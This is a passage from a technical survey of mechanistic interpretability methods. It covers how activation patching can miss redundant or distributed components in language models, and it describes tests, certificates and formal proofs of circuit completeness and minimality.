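The test favours CoAx because it repeats the knockout of three heads that Wang and colleagues used to find the backups. But the result depends on removing the right heads, not just on damaging the model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads and did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The main limitation is that the researcher must already know the primary nodes, which an ordinary search may also have missed.

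### What noising and denoising can each miss

P and Q form an OR structure, because either one is enough. The nodes in a chain form an AND structure, because the behaviour needs all of them. As the earlier example from Heimersheim and Nanda showed, noising misses the members of an OR and denoising misses the members of an AND. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the difference:

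noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Here each effect is a change in performance, either the loss from noising one node or the gain from denoising it. The interaction is between that node and everything else that differs between the two runs. If performance is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt, two-node examples give:

| Structure | Noising one node | Denoising one node | Interaction |
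|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either node is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: both are necessary | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each node adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the interactions were large enough to change the ranking of heads. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, had a denoising effect of 2.58 on the logit difference and an interaction of −2.28, which left a noising effect of only 0.29. It ranked 1st by denoising and 12th by noising. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

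Denoising missed heads that noising found. Nine heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. These heads supply information that later heads use, so restoring one of them has little effect while the later heads still have their noise inputs.

Searching in both directions would find more of these nodes, but not all. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical chains, either of which can do the task. Suppose one chain is A and B, and the other is C and D. Noising A has no effect because C and D still work, and denoising A has no effect because B still has its noise value. All four nodes score zero in both directions, even though noising A and C together destroys the behaviour.

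Interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task in which the prompts differ by one word. It was 0.51 on the name task when the noise prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium on the same task.

Even with high agreement, the list can be incomplete. When the two prompts had their names swapped instead, the correlation on GPT-2 Small rose to 0.92, but all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, dropped out of the top 26. Both prompts then contained a repeated name, so there was less difference for patching to detect.

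A negative interaction also doesn't identify which nodes can replace each other. Three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, had a small interaction of −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. They could see this only by patching the heads together.

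### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers studied redundancy as a problem about causation long before it was found in language models. In a standard example, retold in *Slaying the Hydra*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but it made no difference to whether the bottle broke, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. This is called preemption, and the name movers and their dormant backups have the same structure. If the rocks had arrived together and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking would have been overdetermined, like the behaviour that P and Q support.

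Aaron Mueller applied this argument to neural networks in 2024. Activation patching tests whether the output would have been different if one node had been different. When causes are redundant, changing a node that did cause the output can leave the output unchanged. A small c(n) then correctly measures the effect of changing that node alone, but it doesn't show that the node played no part.

Whether this counts as a miss depends on the researcher's goal. Someone explaining how the intact model chose "Mary" needs to find the name movers and may not need the dormant backups, but someone trying to disable the behaviour needs to find both. A researcher who only wants to know whether removing a single head would change the output can rely on c(n).

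### Ranking nodes by their effects in sets

*Slaying the Hydra* proposes a method that looks for both kinds of redundancy without starting from a known circuit. It first defines the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), which is the average effect of patching over random draws. In each draw, the method picks a random set of nodes to patch and a random set of later nodes, called witnesses, to hold at their clean values. The remaining nodes recompute as usual. The main version of WISE measures the effect as the loss in performance from noising.

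Preemption can be handled by holding other nodes fixed as witnesses. If Billy's rock is held in the air, the outcome depends on Suzy's throw. Similarly, if a dormant backup is held at its inactive value, the outcome depends on the primary node. On the name task, adding witnesses raised the name movers' group score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

Witnesses don't help with P and Q, because both are already active on the clean prompt. Holding Q at its clean value keeps it active, so patching P still has no effect. Only a draw that patches both nodes reveals them, so WISE also patches nodes in sets.

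Estimating WISE for every node by random sampling would take too many runs on a large model. JuntaLearner, the paper's search method, instead learns which sets are worth patching. It works as follows:

1. Give every node an inclusion score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k nodes with the highest totals.
3. Patch those nodes together, with or without witnesses, and measure the loss in performance.
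4. Use a backward pass to raise the scores of nodes that increase the loss, then repeat.
5. Reduce k in stages, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

The large sets at the start can reveal joint effects, and the smaller ones later help separate the members of a good set. The final ranking uses the sum of the gradients from the whole run, with limits that stop one unusual draw from dominating. It doesn't use the inclusion scores, because the optimiser rescales each update and discards information about how large the effects were. After a single run, the researcher can take a circuit of any size from the ranking.

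The main experiments ranked attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks each. The removal score below is the share of the full effect produced by patching only the top heads. The specificity score subtracts the average damage the same patch does to other tasks. All scores are averages over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits, and higher is better.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
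|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head, signed effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of each head, absolute effects | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed scores | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

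JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient methods on removal, but its advantage over exact patching was much smaller. With one setting per model, it led exact patching by only 0.01 on two of the scores, whereas using signed instead of absolute effects improved exact patching by 0.07 to 0.09. The tuned results look better partly because they are the best of 24 to 76 settings for each model and task, chosen using the same scores the table reports.

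Patching sets of heads helped more consistently than holding witnesses fixed. Starting with large sets improved all three scores in all three models, compared with patching one head at a time throughout. Holding all the eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved only specificity. This may be because holding witnesses fixed blocks useful routes as well as backups, so a head that works entirely through later heads can lose its effect.

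JuntaLearner's computation depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not directly on the number of nodes. On Llama, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, and exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, training took 2 to 8 times as long as exact patching. The paper didn't test JuntaLearner on single neurons, where a useful ranking might need many more steps. It gives no upper bound on what the ranking missed.

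### Features spread over many neurons

A node can also look unimportant because the researcher has divided the model into the wrong parts. Suppose the model represents "the city is in Spain" by a pattern across 1,000 neurons, and each neuron has an effect of 0.001. If the effects are additive, patching all 1,000 neurons changes the metric by 1, but a search for single neurons with effects above 0.01 finds none of them. Changing p doesn't help, because without interactions each neuron's expected estimate is 0.001 at every p.

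Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a range of evidence that language models represent features as directions in activation space, which needn't line up with single neurons. A researcher can patch such a direction instead of a neuron. If v is a vector of length 1 that points along it, the patched activation is

n(clean) + [v · (n(noise) − n(clean))] v

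This replaces the part of the activation along v and keeps the rest. In the example, v would have equal entries for the 1,000 neurons, and one patch would reveal their whole joint effect.

However, patching a direction can cause the opposite error and make an unused direction look important. Suppose a node holds two numbers, x and y. The value of x depends on the city but affects nothing later. Changing y would change the answer, but y is 0 on both prompts.

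| Activation | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | −1 | 0 |
| Clean run, after patching the whole node | −1 | 0 |
| Clean run, after patching the diagonal direction | 0 | −1 |

Patching the whole node leaves y at 0, so the answer doesn't change. But patching only the diagonal direction, which combines x and y equally, turns the difference in x into a change in y, and so changes the answer. The direction then appears to carry information about the city, although the model never uses it that way.

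Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that changed the prediction when patched. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because they have many more neurons than outputs. In Chinchilla 70B, each MLP layer maps 32,768 neurons to 8,192 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no influence on the layer's output.

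A researcher can check for the illusion by patching the whole node as well. If the direction has a large effect and the whole node has none, the result is suspect but not necessarily false, because two real features with opposite effects would give the same measurements. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs that cancel this closely. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode the positions of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

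Using sparse autoencoder features as nodes can reduce both errors. A single feature can cover a pattern spread over many neurons. Features are also less likely to be illusory directions, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations, not to find directions that change the prediction when patched. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and the search will miss any effect of the part left out unless the researcher includes that part as another node. Features can also be redundant in the same way as P and Q.

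## Testing or proving that a set of nodes is complete

After verifying the top nodes, a researcher may propose that they form a circuit, meaning that together they carry out the behaviour. The Subsampling bound gives an upper limit on the effect of each node outside that circuit separately. Other researchers have developed tests and certificates for the circuit as a whole, but most of these cannot rule out that the circuit omits an important node.

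### Removing the same nodes from the circuit and the model

On its own, the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues had an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. They knew from the backup heads that a faithful circuit could still leave out parts that the model uses, so they added a completeness criterion. If a circuit C is complete, it should respond in the same way as the full model M when the same nodes are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score should therefore be small:

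|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit without the nodes in K. In the earlier example, R contributes 1 to the logit difference, and either P or Q is enough to supply the other 4. The circuit {P, R} is perfectly faithful because it and the model both score 5. Removing P from both lowers the circuit's score to 1 but leaves the model's at 5, because the model still has Q. The incompleteness score of 4 shows that something is missing from the circuit but doesn't identify which node.

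The number of subsets doubles with every node in the circuit. The name circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, and a circuit of 1,000 neurons would have about 10^301. Wang and colleagues therefore tried only a few subsets. Removing any of ten random subsets gave a small score, and so did removing any one class of heads, such as the name movers. They then built ten more subsets one node at a time, choosing nodes that increased the score. These gave scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

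For comparison, they tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. A high score from any of these searches proves that a circuit is incomplete, but a low one may only mean that the search missed a subset that would have scored high.

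Checking every subset could still miss an important node. Suppose nodes U and V are both outside the circuit, and U adds 2 to the logit difference while V subtracts 2. If their effects are additive, removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the incompleteness score is zero for every K. Patching U alone would still change the logit difference by 2. The criterion can't detect effects that cancel among the outside nodes because it always removes those nodes together.

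### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) avoid searching over subsets by testing for a few statistical properties that a good circuit should have. They tested six circuits made of edges between attention heads and MLP layers. Two were synthetic, compiled into small transformers so that the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier research: the name and year circuits in GPT-2 Small, and circuits for docstrings and for repeating a sequence (induction) in smaller models.

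In three of the tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Number of prompts on which it does | Both synthetic circuits |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's remaining performance is unrelated to its original performance | A general measure of dependence, compared with its values after random shuffling | Both synthetic circuits, induction |
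| Minimality | Removing an edge has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges with a smaller effect | Both synthetic circuits, induction, docstrings |

Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit to get irrelevant edges for the minimality test, assuming that these paths did nothing useful. A circuit fails this test if even one edge is found unnecessary, so they corrected for the number of edges tested. The name and year circuits failed all three tests. A circuit passes if the data don't reject the null hypothesis, although the caption of the results table gives the opposite rule.

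Passing is weak evidence when there are few prompts. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on only 25 per cent of prompts. With 20 prompts, a binomial test at the 5 per cent level would reject the null only if the circuit outperformed the model on three or fewer, so the circuit would pass 77 per cent of the time. With 200 prompts, it would almost always fail. The Subsampling diagnostic avoids this problem because its null hypothesis is that a node was missed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

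Of the three tests, the independence test comes closest to testing completeness. If the circuit omits a backup such as Q, the model can still do the task without the circuit, and its performance will probably remain related to the original model's. But if the behaviour needs both A and B, a circuit containing only A can pass the independence test, because removing A destroys the behaviour. The equivalence test should detect that B is missing, since A can't do the task alone.

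Shi and colleagues also devised two less demanding tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The null hypothesis is that the circuit doesn't beat 90 per cent of the random circuits, so it passes only if there is significant evidence that it does. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the edges.

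Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges outside it. This is good evidence that the circuits contain important parts, but it can't rule out a single important edge among the thousands outside them. The size of the damage was sometimes misleading. When Shi and colleagues patched with swapped tokens, removing the name or year circuit did more damage than patching the entire model.

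The tests were more informative about unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the year circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20 per cent of the edges of the name circuit with little effect.

### How much a discovered circuit varies

A certificate for one circuit is less useful if running the same algorithm again would give a different circuit. According to *Certified Circuits*, Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the same group tested every candidate explanation in toy models and found that several circuits could meet the usual criteria at once.

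*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to complete a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D" and then "A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four groups by token frequency in the training data, and added a control group that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

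The circuits for different groups had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Repeated runs on the same group also gave different circuits, and edges that appeared in only one group's circuit also helped on the other groups. The edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models process common and rare tokens differently.

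To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in those six. The comparison didn't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

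Redundancy can explain why different runs find different circuits even though the model's computation hasn't changed. A greedy algorithm that removes one node at a time keeps only one of the redundant nodes P and Q, and a small change in the prompts can decide which. The resulting circuits, {P, R} and {Q, R}, are both faithful. The paper suggests keeping the edges that most runs select, which is a sensible way to find the stable part of a circuit. The union of the circuits is more useful for finding missed nodes, because here it contains all three nodes.

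The way researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide missing edges. If they keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the edges the algorithm chose, the measured accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher. The higher accuracy may depend on edges that the proposed circuit leaves out.

### Certifying that a decision is stable

To deal with this variation, *Certified Circuits* reruns the discovery algorithm on random subsets of the dataset, made by deleting each example independently with probability p. It labels a component "in" if the algorithm includes it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, "out" if the algorithm excludes it in more than that fraction, and undecided otherwise. The certified circuit contains only the components labelled "in".

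An edit to the original dataset adds, deletes or replaces one example. It makes no difference to a run that deletes the affected example. After r edits, a run deletes all the affected examples with probability p^r, so the share of runs that include a component can change by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts with a share of τ therefore keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

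With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the certificate covers one edit, because one edit could lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst. With p = 0.99, it covers 59 edits.

The paper's theorem states that the label can't change, but the proof shows only that the majority can't. In the example with one edit, a share of 0.55 is still a majority but is below the 0.95 threshold, so the component would become undecided and drop out of the circuit. The proof therefore rules out a switch between "in" and "out" but doesn't guarantee that the circuit stays the same.

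The main language experiments used EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, whose graph had 32,491 edges. They used 100 prompts to find each circuit, 1,000 thinned datasets, and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. Circuits from both methods reached 100 per cent accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, and the table gives the sizes at which they did so.

| Task | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges in certified circuit | Edits covered |
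|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 30.0% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Names, longer prompts | 20.0% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Years | 4.0% | 1.0% | 50 |

The certified circuits are much smaller, although the comparison favours them because it uses the best of nine settings for each task. The method also improved circuits in image classifiers. In ResNet-101, the certified circuit kept 34 per cent of the 3,840 candidate channels and reached 95 per cent accuracy, while the uncertified circuit kept 70 per cent and reached 83 per cent accuracy.

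A large number of covered edits may be less impressive than it appears, because an algorithm that uses almost none of the dataset will be insensitive to edits. An algorithm that ignored the dataset would be perfectly stable. The certificates for 42 and 50 edits used p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100 in each run, and none in 37 per cent of runs unless the program prevents this.

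Certification takes little extra computation when the algorithm scores each example separately and then averages the scores. The program computes the scores once and averages a different subset for each thinned dataset. On ResNet-101, this reduced the time for 1,000 runs from about 1,000 seconds to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single uncertified run. A greedy search such as ACDC couldn't reuse scores this way, because each removal depends on the earlier ones.

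However, a component labeled "out" can still have a large effect. If a gradient method underestimates a saturated head on every prompt, it will exclude the head in every run, and the method will certify that exclusion as stable. The method can also miss redundant nodes. If a greedy algorithm keeps P in half the runs and Q in the other half, both are undecided and the certified circuit contains neither. Undecided components are therefore worth patching individually and together, even though the method discards them.

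### Proving agreement over a continuous range

All the methods so far test a circuit on particular prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification to prove that a circuit agrees with its model over a continuous range of inputs. A verifier calculates output bounds that hold for every input in the range, including untested ones.

Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and a copy of the circuit into a larger network. Both parts receive the same input, and the activations outside the circuit stay at fixed values in the copy. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in the range, such as all images within a small distance of a given image.

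A second version varies the patched activations instead. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, and the activations outside it come from the full model's run on another input z. The verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's output on x for every z in a continuous range. This is much stronger than requiring agreement when the patched activations come from one noise prompt or from an average.

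Hadad and colleagues tested both versions on small image classifiers, using neurons as the nodes for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. They found each circuit by removing nodes one at a time and checking after each removal that the circuit was still faithful. For the first version, they compared circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits checked by the verifier:

| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
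|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet, runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held over the whole range and needed only a few more nodes, but verification took thousands of times longer. The second version took 176 to 5,409 seconds for circuits averaging 5 to 66 nodes. Hadad and colleagues say that modern verifiers can handle models with millions of parameters but that transformers remain a major challenge. These proofs are therefore far from feasible for a search on Pythia-12B.

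### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small their circuits are, which requires a definition of "smallest". They distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes also equals x₂ for every input.

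| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its nodes breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two unnecessary nodes, v₂ and v₃, which can only be removed together. The subset-minimal circuit has no unnecessary nodes but is larger than the smallest circuit.

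Stronger guarantees require more faithfulness checks. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit. The whole network is faithful and an empty one isn't, so if a program removes nodes in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit. The search finds such a removal by repeatedly halving the section of the list it is searching. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeated passes through the remaining nodes until removing any one of them would break the circuit.

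| Method | Checks for N nodes | 144 heads | 5.16 million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search (quasi-minimal) | About log₂ N | 8 | 23 |
| One pass | N | 144 | 5.16 million |
| Repeated passes (locally minimal) | Up to N(N + 1)/2 | 10,440 | 13 trillion |

If faithfulness is monotonic, so that adding nodes never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, one pass is enough for the stronger guarantee of subset-minimality. Monotonicity can fail in language models. For example, adding a head that lowers the correct name's score can move a circuit's output away from the model's. Shi and colleagues also found that the faithfulness of the name circuit rose and fell as they removed edges.

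When faithfulness is monotonic, Hadad and colleagues also use blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of nodes from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest set of nodes that includes at least one from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. They searched for blocking sets of up to three nodes, which gave a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit and sometimes the circuit itself.

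Blocking sets could also help find redundant nodes. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose a circuit must keep a logit difference of at least 4.5 to count as faithful. Then {P, Q} is a blocking set, and finding it reveals Q even if the current circuit contains only P. Testing every pair among 144 heads takes 10,296 checks, which may be practical with ordinary patching, but testing every pair among millions of neurons is infeasible.

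### Whether a verified circuit can omit an important node

The smallest faithful circuit can omit nodes with large individual effects. In the XOR network, {v₁} is faithful, yet changing v₂ alone reverses the output because v₃ no longer cancels v₂. Changing v₃, v₄ or v₅ alone also reverses the output. A search for nodes with large c(n) should find all four of these nodes, which a search for the smallest circuit discards.

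The proof over patched activations doesn't prevent this. If all the nodes outside {v₁} take their values from another input z, v₂ and v₃ change together and still cancel, as do v₄ and v₅. The circuit therefore passes for every z.

It would fail if the range also included mixtures, in which v₂ comes from one input and v₃ from another. Only circuits containing all of v₁ to v₅ could then pass. In general, a proof that covers every such mixture, including the clean activations, would show that changing one outside node while holding the others at their clean values moves the output by no more than δ. This doesn't bound c(n), because ordinary patching also lets the other outside nodes change in response.

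In their monotonicity theorem, Hadad and colleagues assume that the range contains these mixtures. But their encoding takes all the outside activations from a single run of the model, so the proof covers mixtures only when that assumption holds.

### Questions with no known fast algorithm

Faster verifiers wouldn't remove every obstacle, because some questions about circuits are hard even when checking a single circuit is easy. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can answer them for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Many remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough, or when certain features of the model or circuit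 are kept small.

Less ambitious questions can be much easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues' binary search, for instance, finds a quasi-minimal circuit with only a logarithmic number of checks. A particular trained network may also be easier to analyse than their worst-case results suggest. For example, choosing the smallest set of nodes that includes one from every blocking set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often do it efficiently.
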